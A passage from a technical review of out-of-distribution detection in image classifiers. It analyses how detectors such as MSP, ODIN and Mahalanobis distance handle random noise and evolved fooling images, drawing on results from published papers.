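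All five classifiers have a higher FPR95 with CIFAR-100, probably because of the threshold. They get 20% to 31% of the CIFAR-100 test images wrong and presumably assign low confidence to many more, so a detector has to set a very low threshold to accept 95% of the images. Noise can then pass with modest confidence. VGG-16 and DenseNet have almost the same FPR95, at 94.9% and 95.4%, but only VGG-16 usually gives a noise image more confidence than a real photograph, as its AUROC of 12.5% shows.

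A small change in the training data can have a large effect on results for noise. When Liang and colleagues trained WRN-40-4 on only 80 of the 100 classes, the FPR95 of MSP rose from 77.2% to 99.7% on Gaussian noise and from 84.7% to 99.7% on uniform noise. It changed by less than three percentage points on their five sets of natural images.

ODIN looks much better in the same paper. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was at most 3.3% on either type of noise for the three networks tested. Liang and colleagues tuned the settings on the same noise, which improved these results. With the 80-class WRN-40-4, ODIN still accepted 48.6% of the uniform noise.

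Sometimes the pixel nudge alone produced the improvement. For DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the best temperature for noise was 1, which leaves the softmax unchanged, yet FPR95 on Gaussian noise fell from 95.4% to 0.2%. Liang and colleagues argue that the nudge works because, at equal confidence, an ID image tends to have a larger gradient than an OOD image, so the same small step raises the ID image's confidence more.

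Abdelzad and colleagues found ODIN much less reliable. They fixed the temperature at 1,000 and tuned only the size of the nudge. With ResNet-44 on CIFAR-100, ODIN had an FPR95 of 89.3% on Gaussian noise, worse than the 68.5% of plain MSP, and its AUROC fell to 18.8%. The fixed temperature may be part of the reason, because the best value in the earlier paper was sometimes 1.

Their own detector ignores the classifier's output. It takes one early layer, averages the strength of each channel over the whole image, and learns a boundary around the averages of the training images. They chose the layer using a set of ordinary OOD images, not noise. The detector had an FPR95 of 0.0% and an AUROC of 100% on both kinds of noise, for every network they tried.

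Random noise is easy to detect because a network's early layers respond to edges and fine texture, and noise has far more fine texture than any photograph. The detector that scored perfectly on noise still accepted 21.9% of the photographs from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, when the network was VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100.

*A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported unusual results. MSP had an FPR95 of 99.60% and an AUROC of 89.13% on uniform noise, and 99.77% and 88.08% on Gaussian noise. ODIN performed similarly, with an FPR95 above 99% and an AUROC of about 90% on both. The paper's noise section doesn't name the network or the ID data, and it gives the mean of the Gaussian noise but not its variance, so nobody could repeat the test exactly from that description.

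### How a good AUROC goes with a near-total FPR95

A detector can have a fairly high AUROC of 89% and still have an FPR95 of 99.6% if all the noise images get nearly the same score. An FPR95 that high makes the detector useless at the threshold where its true positive rate is 95%.

Suppose they all get exactly the same score, and let q be the share of ID images that score lower. A random ID image then beats a random noise image with probability 1 − q, which is the AUROC. The threshold for FPR95 sits at the score that 5% of ID images fall below. If q is more than 5%, every noise image is above the threshold, and if q is less than 5%, every one is below it:

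AUROC = 1 − q

FPR95 = 100% if q > 5%, and 0% if q < 5%

AUROC therefore changes smoothly with q, while FPR95 jumps. If retraining a network moves q from 4% to 6%, AUROC falls from 96% to 94% and FPR95 goes from 0% to 100%.

We can check this against the published results by calculating q from the AUROC and using it to predict FPR95. Apart from these q values and predictions, the numbers below come from the three papers.

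| MSP result | AUROC | q | Predicted FPR95 | Reported FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, uniform | 89.13% | 10.9% | 100% | 99.60% |
| Fan and colleagues, Gaussian | 88.08% | 11.9% | 100% | 99.77% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100, Gaussian | 84.3% | 15.7% | 100% | 99.2% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, uniform | 96.5% | 3.5% | 0% | 23.5% |
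| ResNet-44, CIFAR-100, uniform | 72.6% | 27.4% | 100% | 47.7% |

The first four predictions are correct to within one percentage point. They could easily have failed, because an AUROC of 84.3% is compatible with any FPR95 from 11% to 100% if the scores can vary freely. In the DenseNet case, q is close to 5%, so a small spread in the scores pushes some of the noise over the threshold. The ResNet-44 result doesn't fit at all, so its noise scores must vary widely.

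The pattern holds across the eighteen MSP results that Liang and colleagues report for their CIFAR networks, including the 80-class ones. Six have an AUROC above 95% and an FPR95 between 0.3% and 26.6%. The other twelve have an AUROC between 64.3% and 86.4% and an FPR95 between 77.2% and 100%.

Which test is harder can therefore depend on the measure used. For WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100, MSP has an AUROC of 84.3% on Gaussian noise and 82.0% on cropped TinyImageNet photographs, which makes the noise slightly easier. But its FPR95 is 99.2% on the noise and 66.6% on the photographs, which makes the noise much harder.

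When the noise scores vary, each noise image has its own q. AUROC is then one minus the average q, and FPR95 is the share of noise images whose q is above 5%. From these two figures, we can estimate how the accepted noise images rank, which the papers don't report.

Abdelzad and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to separate digits from Gaussian noise, measuring it near the end of the network after perturbing the pixels slightly, as ODIN does. They got an FPR95 of 26.7% and an AUROC of 77.7%. The detector flagged 73.3% of the noise images, rating each as less digit-like than at least 95% of the real digits. These images contribute between 69.6 and 73.3 points of the AUROC, which leaves 4.4 to 8.1 points for the 26.7% it accepted. The detector must therefore have rated the accepted images as more digit-like, on average, than 70% to 84% of the real digits.

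This noise was therefore closer to a class mean than most digits are, which is the failure that the formula for Mahalanobis distance allows. It didn't happen with either ResNet-44 classifier, where Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of at most 0.04% on either type of noise.

### Why noise images score alike

Noise images differ pixel by pixel but have almost identical averages. A single value in uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.289. One colour channel of a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 such values, so the standard deviation of their mean is 0.289/√1,024, or about 0.009. In 95% of the images, the channel's mean is therefore between 0.48 and 0.52. At 224 × 224 pixels, the standard deviation of the mean drops to 0.0013. The means of photographs vary far more, from night scenes to snowfields.

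The same argument applies to contrast, the number of edges and any other quantity that averages a local measurement over the image. A convolutional network computes many such quantities. It applies the same small filters at every position, and most modern designs average the results over all positions just before the last layer. Two noise images should therefore produce similar features at the last layer and get similar scores.

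Some networks respond more similarly to different noise images than others. Deep layers average over fewer positions, and those positions respond to overlapping parts of the image, so less of the randomness cancels. Later layers can also magnify small differences. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network labelled 49.7% of its false positives as frogs. It never chose five of the other classes, so the rest must have been birds, cats, deer or dogs. That network's outputs for noise therefore vary, but only within a small part of the possible range. The argument is weaker for a fully connected digit classifier, which doesn't average over positions.

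Clustering would also explain why Fan and colleagues could repair MSP so easily. Their method fits a linear formula that predicts each image's MSP from its features across a whole batch of test images, then uses the prediction as the new score. On uniform noise, FPR95 fell from 99.60% to 0.01%. If the noise images have nearly the same features and the same MSP, the formula barely changes their scores. The least confident ID images are probably scattered among confident ones in feature space, so the formula raises their scores towards those of their neighbours. The bottom 5% of ID images then score above the noise. Fan and colleagues don't offer this account of their noise results, but it fits the numbers. It also suggests that the repair depends on having many noise images in the batch, so it may not work when a camera sends a single frame of static.

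A test set of 10,000 noise images is thus close to one test point measured 10,000 times, and ten images would usually give much the same answer. PyTorch-OOD draws a new image each time the same item is loaded, which should hardly affect the result. The extra images narrow the margin of error for one network on one recipe, but they don't show whether another training run of the same design would put q on the other side of 5%, which is the larger uncertainty. Only training more networks can settle that, and Liang and colleagues report a single figure for each network, with no spread across runs.

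Small differences between the two noise types deserve little weight for the same reason. The noise labels in the paper by Liang and colleagues are also inconsistent. In its main results, DenseNet on CIFAR-10 has an FPR95 of 23.5% on uniform noise and 12.3% on Gaussian noise, but an appendix swaps the two numbers. The WRN-28-10 figures are swapped as well, so it is unclear which noise was harder for either network.

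### What a random sample misses

A handful of sampled noise images is enough to expose a gross failure. A detector that accepts 99% of them, as MSP did with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, can't be trusted to flag even textures with no structure.

A good result on random noise is much less informative than a bad one, because images that fool the network may be very close to the sampled ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 network 1,000 noise images, and it classified none of them as a truck. From that sample alone, we could be 95% confident that the network classifies fewer than about 0.3% of such images as trucks. But when they moved a noise image one step along the gradient that raises the probability of "truck", the network classified it as a truck every time. Averaged over all ten classes, one step produced the target class 75.3% of the time.

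They also trained a maxout network until its error rate on Gaussian noise was zero, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Changing a noise image by a single gradient step could still fool it. This network would have scored almost perfectly on any test that used new samples of the same kind of noise.

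## How fooling images are evolved

Goodfellow and colleagues needed a network's gradients to alter random noise so that the network classified it as a truck. Nguyen and colleagues got similar results mostly by trial and error. They changed an image at random, checked the classifier's confidence, and kept the change if the confidence rose. This search needs only the classifier's output, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret.

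### One champion per class

The search uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in general form. It keeps an archive of the best solution found for each kind the user wants, such as the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. For fooling images, the archive keeps one image per class, so ImageNet needs 1,000 images.

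1. Generate random images, run them through the classifier, and make the image with the highest confidence for each class its first champion.
2. Pick a champion at random.
3. Copy it and alter the copy at random. This is the mutation.
4. Run the copy through the classifier, which returns a probability for every class.
5. Compare each probability with that of the current champion for the same class. Wherever the copy's is higher, the copy becomes the new champion.
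6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the champions for dog, cat and truck have confidences of 40%, 30% and 35%. A mutated copy of the dog champion gets 38% for dog, 10% for cat and 52% for truck. A search for dogs alone would discard it, but here it becomes the truck champion. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching, and they cite an experiment in which it produced better solutions than a separate search for each place in the archive. It seems to have mattered less for fooling images, since Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results but less efficiently.

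### Pixels, patterns and gradients

The look of the images depends mainly on the encoding, the description that the mutations alter. A direct encoding is a list of pixel values. For an ImageNet image of 256 × 256 pixels, it has three numbers per pixel (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 in all. The numbers start out random and mutate independently. Nothing makes neighbouring pixels alike, so the images still look like static after thousands of generations.

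In the second encoding, mutations alter a CPPN, the small network that turns a pixel's coordinates into a colour. Each node applies a sine, a Gaussian, a sigmoid or a linear function. A Gaussian has the same value at x and −x, so an image that depends on x through a Gaussian is symmetric from left to right. A sine of y repeats from top to bottom, so a brightness of sin(10y) produces horizontal stripes, and changing the 10 to 20 doubles their number. With a direct encoding, the same change would take tens of thousands of coordinated mutations. The CPPNs start without hidden nodes and gain them over time, so the search starts with simple patterns.

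CPPNs can also draw recognisable images. On the website PicBreeder, visitors evolve CPPN images by choosing the ones they like, and an ImageNet classifier's top label often fits the name the visitor gave the image. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own search would produce recognisable images.

The third method, gradient ascent, does need the network's weights. It starts from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added and repeatedly adjusts all the pixel values to raise the probability of the chosen class. Without further constraints, this continues until confidence reaches 99.99% and produces mostly unrecognisable images. If each step also pulls the result slightly back towards the average image, some features of the class become visible and mean confidence is 98.6%.

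### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding produced unrecognisable images of all ten digits at 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. Median confidence reached 99.99% by generation 200 with either encoding.

Fooling networks trained on ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had a median confidence of only 21.59% in directly encoded images, although its confidence reached at least 99% for 45 classes. For CPPN-encoded images, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

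For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set through the same network. The network's median confidence was 60.3% overall, 86.7% on the photographs it classified correctly and 33.7% on those it misclassified. More than half of the CPPN champions therefore received higher confidence than the median photograph. An MSP threshold that accepts 95% of the photographs must be below 60.3%, so it would also accept most of these champions.

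### What raises the confidence

Many CPPN images contain some feature of their class. The "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue, the "baseball" is white with red stitches, and the "remote control" has rows of buttons. Images evolved to be classified as a handwritten 1 tend to have vertical bars. The search only has to produce something that distinguishes a class from the others, so adding the rest of the object doesn't help.

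Many images also repeat the same element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell, though only slightly. They conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects, because photographs seldom show an endless array of buttons, for example. The small drops are only weak evidence for this, since CPPNs produce repetition whether or not it raises confidence, but they do show that the extra copies didn't lower confidence.

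Different runs evolved different patterns for the same class, so a network has many weaknesses for each class, and a set of fooling images samples only some of them. Within a run, the highest-scoring images for closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, were often similar.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, objected that a network may be responding to real features of the class, such as the shell pattern in an "armadillo" image. They therefore made images with a single background colour and a few altered pixels, such as five in a 32 × 32 image. Complex networks such as ResNet-50 still classified these with high confidence.

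Kumano and colleagues also worked out when these images exist for simple models. Take a linear classifier with two classes and pixel values from 0 to 1, and let δᵢ be the difference between the two classes' weights for pixel i. A black image with k white pixels can reach confidence M in the first class if

sum of the k largest δᵢ ≥ ln(M / (1 − M))

For 90% confidence, the right-hand side is 2.2, so five pixels need an average δ of 0.44. They argue that almost all linear classifiers meet the condition, using an example with pixel values up to 255. This argument seems too hasty, because a classifier trained on larger pixel values can have correspondingly smaller weights. If all the weight differences are around 0.01, changing five pixels has almost no effect. The condition requires a few pixels with unusually large weights.

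In deep networks, the features of these sparse images became similar to those of natural images after several layers, which is a problem for feature-based detectors. Of four small network designs, a convolutional network with max pooling was the easiest to fool. Max pooling keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood and discards its exact position, so this result fits the idea that networks are too insensitive to how parts are arranged.

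### Why dogs and cats resisted

The CPPN search did worst on about 130 dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs and cats than of most other things, so the network may have learned them better and be harder to fool. The other is that a pattern that raises the logit for one breed also raises the logits for similar breeds, so the softmax divides the probability among them. If ten breeds get equally high logits, none can have a probability above 10%.

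Adding up the probabilities of all the dog classes would help decide between the two explanations, and a high total would support the second. In that case, low softmax confidence would be weak evidence that the energy score is also low, because the energy score rises when many logits rise together.

### Transfer to other networks

Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random starting weights and evolved 1,000 images against each. On average, the other copy gave 64.4% of the images the same top label, compared with about 0.1% by chance. But both copies gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. For MNIST networks, the corresponding figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

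Fooling images transferred less often between networks with different designs. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet.

These percentages probably understate how well the images would fool a detector, because they count only matching labels. A confidence detector accepts an image that gets high confidence in any class, even if the label has changed from "starfish" to "baseball".

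Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet at once, by averaging the three networks' confidence. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Each network must have given those images at least 70%, because the other two can't exceed 100%. The median of 65.2% is less impressive, because CaffeNet is a slight variation on AlexNet, and an image that completely fooled those two and not GoogLeNet at all would average 66.7%.

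### SPOOF and newer classifiers

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and on two newer classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a much simpler search, called SPOOF, which starts with a black image and a target class. It picks a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, sets that value to a random number between 0 and 1, and queries the classifier. If the target's probability has risen, it keeps the change; otherwise it undoes it. It repeats this 50,000 times for each class, with no archive or population.

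The table shows median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct, original budget | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

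With the original budgets, the AlexNet results are close to those from 2014. In the extended runs, the direct encoding's median confidence on AlexNet rises from 25.89% to 99.91%, so its earlier failure was due to the limited search. AlexNet gives high confidence to static-like images for nearly every class.

The original mutation schedule may have contributed to that failure. In the 2014 experiment, each number started with a 10% chance of mutating, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations. After 15,000 generations it would have been about 0.0003%. Each image had 196,608 numbers, so a copy would then have differed from its parent by fewer than one number on average, and the last quarter of the run could hardly have improved the images.

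SPOOF's final images are nearly empty. It changed 1.25% of the pixels for ResNet-50, 2.35% for AlexNet and 3.62% for ViT-B/16, or about 630, 1,180 and 1,820 of the 50,176 pixels. Gupta and colleagues report that Kumano and colleagues' earlier sparse method failed on ImageNet. SPOOF changed many more pixels than that method, which probably explains part of the difference.

SPOOF's medians, however, overstate how well it worked across classes. Its mean confidence was 99.4% on ViT-B/16 but only 79.5% on ResNet-50 and 75.4% on AlexNet, so it failed to reach high confidence for a sizeable minority of classes on those two networks. On AlexNet, both extended evolutionary searches had means above 91%. SPOOF was between four and ten times faster than the extended direct search with the same number of queries, and much faster than the extended CPPN search, which took over 70 hours per classifier.

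The transformer, ViT-B/16, was the easiest of the three models to fool with static or sparse pixels. SPOOF's median on it passed 95% after 13,700 queries, and the direct encoding did so within its original budget. CPPN patterns worked better on AlexNet. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation, so its vulnerability fits the earlier calculation that bounded logits give little protection. But it is the only transformer in the comparison, and its training may matter as much as its design.

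ResNet-50 was the hardest classifier to fool with either evolutionary search, but SPOOF reached a median confidence of 98% on it. SPOOF also worked from a white image, though with some delay, and worked least well from random pixels. It still reached high confidence after Gupta and colleagues retrained each classifier's last layer with fooling images as an extra class. Gupta and colleagues describe ViT-B/16 as arguably the current state of the art, which overrates a design from 2020. Their results show that classifiers newer than AlexNet can also be fooled, but don't cover the strongest image classifiers of 2025.

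### A test with known answers

Whether a fooling image contains nothing of its class is partly a matter of opinion. Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, avoided this problem by applying a similar greedy search to tiny computer programs. The programs run in Avida, a simulated world in which some programs can copy themselves. An earlier exhaustive search of the roughly 5.4 trillion possible nine-instruction programs had found exactly 36,171 that copy themselves.

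Gupta and Adami trained a small neural network to recognise the self-copiers, and it was right on 99.97% of a balanced test set. They then ran 1,560 searches that changed one instruction at a time and kept any change that raised the network's confidence. Every search raised that confidence to practically 100% within 150 queries, but none ended at a real self-copier. Most ended three or four instructions away from the nearest one. With a smaller network, 3% to 4% of the searches found a real self-copier. Other types of classifier were also vulnerable, though random forests were slightly more resistant.

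The network's test errors may explain why the search goes wrong. The network wrongly accepted 2 of the 3,618 programs in the test set that can't copy themselves. If that rate holds for all possible programs, it would wrongly accept about 3 billion of them, or about 80,000 for every real self-copier. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but even at a hundredth of that rate, the wrongly accepted programs would far outnumber the real self-copiers.

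### Images that match many captions

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures their cosine similarity, so it has no fixed list of classes. A well-matched pair typically scores only about 0.3, where the maximum is 1.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that match many captions at once. Their search maximises the image's lowest similarity to any target caption, so matching a few captions very well isn't enough. They used gradient ascent from a random image, a variant of it that makes limited changes to a real photograph, and an evolutionary search.

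The evolutionary search works on 7,056 numbers rather than on pixels. The decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns these numbers into a picture. In each round, the search draws about 31 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. Running 18,000 rounds takes about 560,000 queries.

For ten captions naming famous paintings, the real paintings had match scores between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The image made by gradient ascent scored about 0.54 with all ten titles, higher than any of the real paintings, including the *Mona Lisa*. The evolved image mostly scored about 0.33. A random noise image never scored above 0.18, so it did not fool the model here.

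In a second experiment, Freiberger and colleagues evolved one image to target 25 ImageNet classes. It scored higher than 97.9% of the real photographs of those classes and 74% of the photographs of the other 975 classes.

They attribute the weakness to CLIP's modality gap, meaning that the vectors for images and captions lie in separate regions. Ordinary images can't get very close to any caption, but an unusual image may lie outside the normal image region and closer to many captions at once. When they moved the two regions closer together, the evolved image beat only 1.3% of the photographs. A new image evolved against the modified model still beat 38.6%, so the change reduces the vulnerability but doesn't remove it. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same kind, were also vulnerable.

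These images would probably affect detectors in the opposite way to the images evolved against AlexNet. When an image matches ten captions almost equally well, the model spreads the softmax probability over all ten, so MSP might flag the image, but a detector that uses the highest similarity would accept it.

### Searching for objects instead of patterns

Searching through an image generator can also produce pictures that people can classify. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of evolutionary search on the inputs of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. They looked for images that one classifier confidently assigns to one class, such as lion, and a second classifier to another, such as race car. All four of their classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resist small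 changes to an image. The search still found 1,008 suitable images. Each classifier agreed with people's choice between the two labels on only about half of the images evolved against it, the rate expected from guessing.

Earlier searches of this kind altered pixels directly, and when both classifiers were adversarially trained, the results were often unrecognisable. The encoding therefore helps determine whether a search produces a fooling image or a picture of something that a classifier mislabels. Reznik and colleagues prefer recognisable images because classifiers learn to tell objects from one another, not from arbitrary non-objects. This reasoning is fair for classifiers, but it does not excuse an out-of-distribution detector, which has to tell objects from non-objects.

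## Experiments that run fooling images through detectors

An image evolved to get high confidence from a classifier should pass any detector that uses only that confidence. It is less obvious whether it would also pass other detectors. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) by running the same four detectors on Gaussian noise, uniform noise and fooling images.

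### Noise and fooling images on the same classifiers

Zhao and colleagues used five classifiers. One was LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, and the others were a VGG-16 and a ResNet for each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They made 10,000 images of each noise type, using Liang and colleagues' recipe for the Gaussian noise. They also used Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search to make 10,000 fooling images per model. Each fooling image had to reach at least 99.99% confidence on LeNet or 99.9% on the larger networks.

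The table shows the share of images that each detector flagged when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images. This equals 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better.

| Classifier (ID data) | Test images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Gaussian | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | Uniform | 99.27% | 100.0% | 99.25% | 100.0% |
| | Fooling | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.07% | 100.0% |
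| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | Gaussian | 7.75% | 58.42% | 97.43% | 100.0% |
| | Uniform | 49.56% | 87.79% | 99.81% | 100.0% |
| | Fooling | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.23% |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | Gaussian | 30.22% | 58.51% | 33.67% | 100.0% |
| | Uniform | 24.56% | 53.40% | 23.48% | 100.0% |
| | Fooling | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.83% | 100.0% |
| VGG-16 (SVHN) | Gaussian | 84.76% | 91.95% | 80.21% | 99.53% |
| | Uniform | 90.49% | 96.35% | 83.88% | 98.99% |
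| | Fooling | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ResNet (SVHN) | Gaussian | 83.52% | 93.28% | 66.61% | 100.0% |
| | Uniform | 82.68% | 93.08% | 62.76% | 99.98% |
| | Fooling | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.30% | 96.93% |

MSP and ODIN detected no fooling images on any of the five classifiers, although both detected nearly all the noise on MNIST. A perfect score on noise therefore does not predict how well a detector will identify fooling images.

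Zhao and colleagues tested a weak version of the Mahalanobis detector. They measured distances between logits, not between the features of earlier layers, and a ten-class classifier has only ten logits. This version also did badly on photographs, flagging only 24.77% of the house numbers in SVHN with the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Its low rates on fooling images therefore don't show that Mahalanobis distance would fail on richer features.

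Their own detector uses two layers, usually an early one and the logits. For each class, it fits a sphere around the ID training data in each layer. It checks how well a new image fits the two spheres of its predicted class, giving both layers equal weight. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, it flagged 97.23% of the fooling images but only 68.07% of the house numbers. Fooling images seem to be difficult for scores that use only the end of the network, rather than for detectors in general.

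The scores in the near-perfect column may be slightly inflated. Zhao and colleagues used a mixed set of OOD images to choose the early layer, and for the CIFAR-10 ResNet they checked the equal weighting on the test sets themselves, including Gaussian noise. They didn't report the early layer's results on fooling images separately, so it is unclear how much that layer contributed.

The AUROC values for fooling images are much less uniform than the detection rates.

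| Classifier (ID data) | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 75.56% | 86.73% | 68.61% | 99.74% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 71.60% | 79.53% | 71.82% | 98.14% |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 72.84% | 82.74% | 76.65% | 99.73% |
| VGG-16 (SVHN) | 16.65% | 19.45% | 37.91% | 98.39% |
| ResNet (SVHN) | 42.09% | 46.74% | 53.18% | 98.63% |

The paper's noise results contain an error in the row for uniform noise on the SVHN ResNet. The row lists AUROC values of 42.09% for MSP and 46.74% for ODIN, exactly the values in the fooling row below it. MSP flagged 82.68% of this noise, and every flagged image scores below at least 95% of the ID images, so its AUROC must be at least 0.8268 × 0.95, or 78.5%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 88.4% for ODIN. The true values are probably close to those for Gaussian noise on the same network, 97.28% for MSP and 98.32%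 for ODIN.

### Why confidence detectors score zero

Zhao and colleagues suggest that fooling images are hard to detect because they differ from the anomalies that earlier methods considered. For MSP, a simpler explanation is that the test set contains only images with a confidence of at least 99.9%. MSP's score is that same confidence, so it can flag an image only if its threshold is above 99.9%.

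A threshold above 99.9% that still accepts 95% of the test photographs is hardly possible for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which labels only 91.65% of them correctly. The network would have to mislabel at least 3.35% of the photographs with more than 99.9% confidence. At any lower threshold, MSP accepts all 10,000 fooling images, which we can infer without running the experiment.

The same rule explains how MSP can have an AUROC of about 75% while detecting none of the fooling images. Suppose a digit classifier gives 75 of 100 real digits a confidence of 99.999%, another 20 between 98% and 99.98%, and the last five less than 98%. The threshold is then 98%. If every fooling image has a confidence of 99.99%, all of them pass, but 75 of the 100 digits rank above them, so AUROC is 75%.

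This AUROC depends on where the search stopped. If the search had continued until every image reached 99.9999% confidence, AUROC in the example would have dropped from 75% to zero, perhaps with hardly any visible change in the images. The values for MSP and ODIN therefore depend mostly on how the stopping threshold compares with the classifier's usual confidence on real images. That may be why VGG-16 has an AUROC of 71.60% on CIFAR-10 and 16.65% on SVHN with the same 99.9% cut-off.

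ODIN's zeros follow a little less automatically from the selection rule. At a high temperature, ODIN ranks images roughly by how far the top logit is above the average. With ten classes, a confidence of 99.9% requires the top logit to exceed the average of the other nine by at least 9.1. But an uncertain photograph with two high logits and eight very low ones can also have a large lead over the average, so the ODIN threshold could still be above the score of a fooling image with a lead of 9.1. ODIN had a higher AUROC than MSP on all five classifiers, but this didn't help at the 95% threshold.

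### What the zero adds

Given the selection rule, the informative result is that Zhao and colleagues found thousands of images for the test set using ordinary VGG and ResNet classifiers. They would have found none using a classifier whose confidence fell to 1/K away from its training data.

The other useful quantity is the number of queries needed to produce a fooling image. The simple search by Gupta and colleagues used 50,000 queries per class to reach a median confidence of 98% on ResNet-50. At 100 queries per second, that takes less than ten minutes per class. Anyone who can query a classifier that often can probably get a meaningless image past its MSP detector. This matters to users who rely on the detector as a defence, even if no camera will ever produce such an image.

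The detection rate doesn't show how many searches failed or how many queries the successful ones needed, and Zhao and colleagues don't report either number. Even if 999 of every 1,000 searches had failed, they could still have gathered 10,000 successful images, and MSP would have flagged 0.0% of them. The share of searches that succeed within a fixed number of queries would be a better measure of a classifier's weakness than the share of successful images that pass the detector.

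### OpenMax and the pattern across all the logits

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax that adds an "unknown" class. They tested it on 15,000 fooling images by Nguyen and colleagues, some made by evolution and others by gradient ascent. Their work came before that of Zhao and colleagues, who write that no earlier work aimed to detect fooling images.

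OpenMax compares an image's whole list of logits with the average list for a class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish as well as for hammerheads. A fooling image usually doesn't reproduce this pattern, because the search selects only for the target class. Bendale and Boult saw many very low logits in such images. They suggest that lowering the logits of competing classes was an easy way to raise the target's softmax probability.

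To set up OpenMax, they averaged each class's logits over the training images that the network classified correctly. They then fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances from each average. For a new image, the distribution converts its distance from a class's average into a probability that the image is an outlier. OpenMax uses these probabilities to reduce the ten highest logits and adds the amount removed to the unknown class.

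Suppose an image has a "baseball" logit of 20 and all its other logits are near zero. If OpenMax removes 80% of the top logit, "baseball" keeps 4 and "unknown" gets 16. After the softmax, "unknown" has a probability of over 99.9%, so OpenMax rejects the image. It also rejects images whose highest remaining probability is below a threshold, because an image of an unfamiliar fish may produce a normal pattern of logits with low values.

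The test on AlexNet combined the fooling images with 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 15,000 photographs from 360 categories outside the classifier's list. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best confidence threshold, and 9,847 more than a softmax with no threshold. A softmax with no threshold rejects nothing, so OpenMax must have correctly rejected at least 9,847 of the 30,000 unknown and fooling images. These totals don't show how many of the rejected images were fooling images.

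OpenMax and the Mahalanobis detector of Zhao and colleagues both measure distances between logits. OpenMax had an advantage because it worked with 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, while the Mahalanobis detector worked with only ten, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. An image therefore had to match a much more detailed pattern of logits to get past OpenMax.

### Three ways to choose the images

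The result of a fooling-image test depends on which model the search queried. PyTorch-OOD's fixed set of fooling images makes results easy to compare, but MSP may pass only because the images don't transfer to the classifier under test.

PyTorch-OOD's code loads every image from generation 5,000 of the ten runs, with no minimum confidence, so the set also includes unsuccessful fooling images. If those runs resembled the original experiment, about 1,300 of the 10,000 images belong to the dog and cat classes, on which the search did worst. MSP might flag many of them even when applied to the network that guided their evolution.

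Zhao and colleagues evolved new images against the classifier under test, which removes the uncertainty about whether images evolved against another classifier would also fool this one. The test then measures whether a detector uses information that the classifier's confidence doesn't contain.

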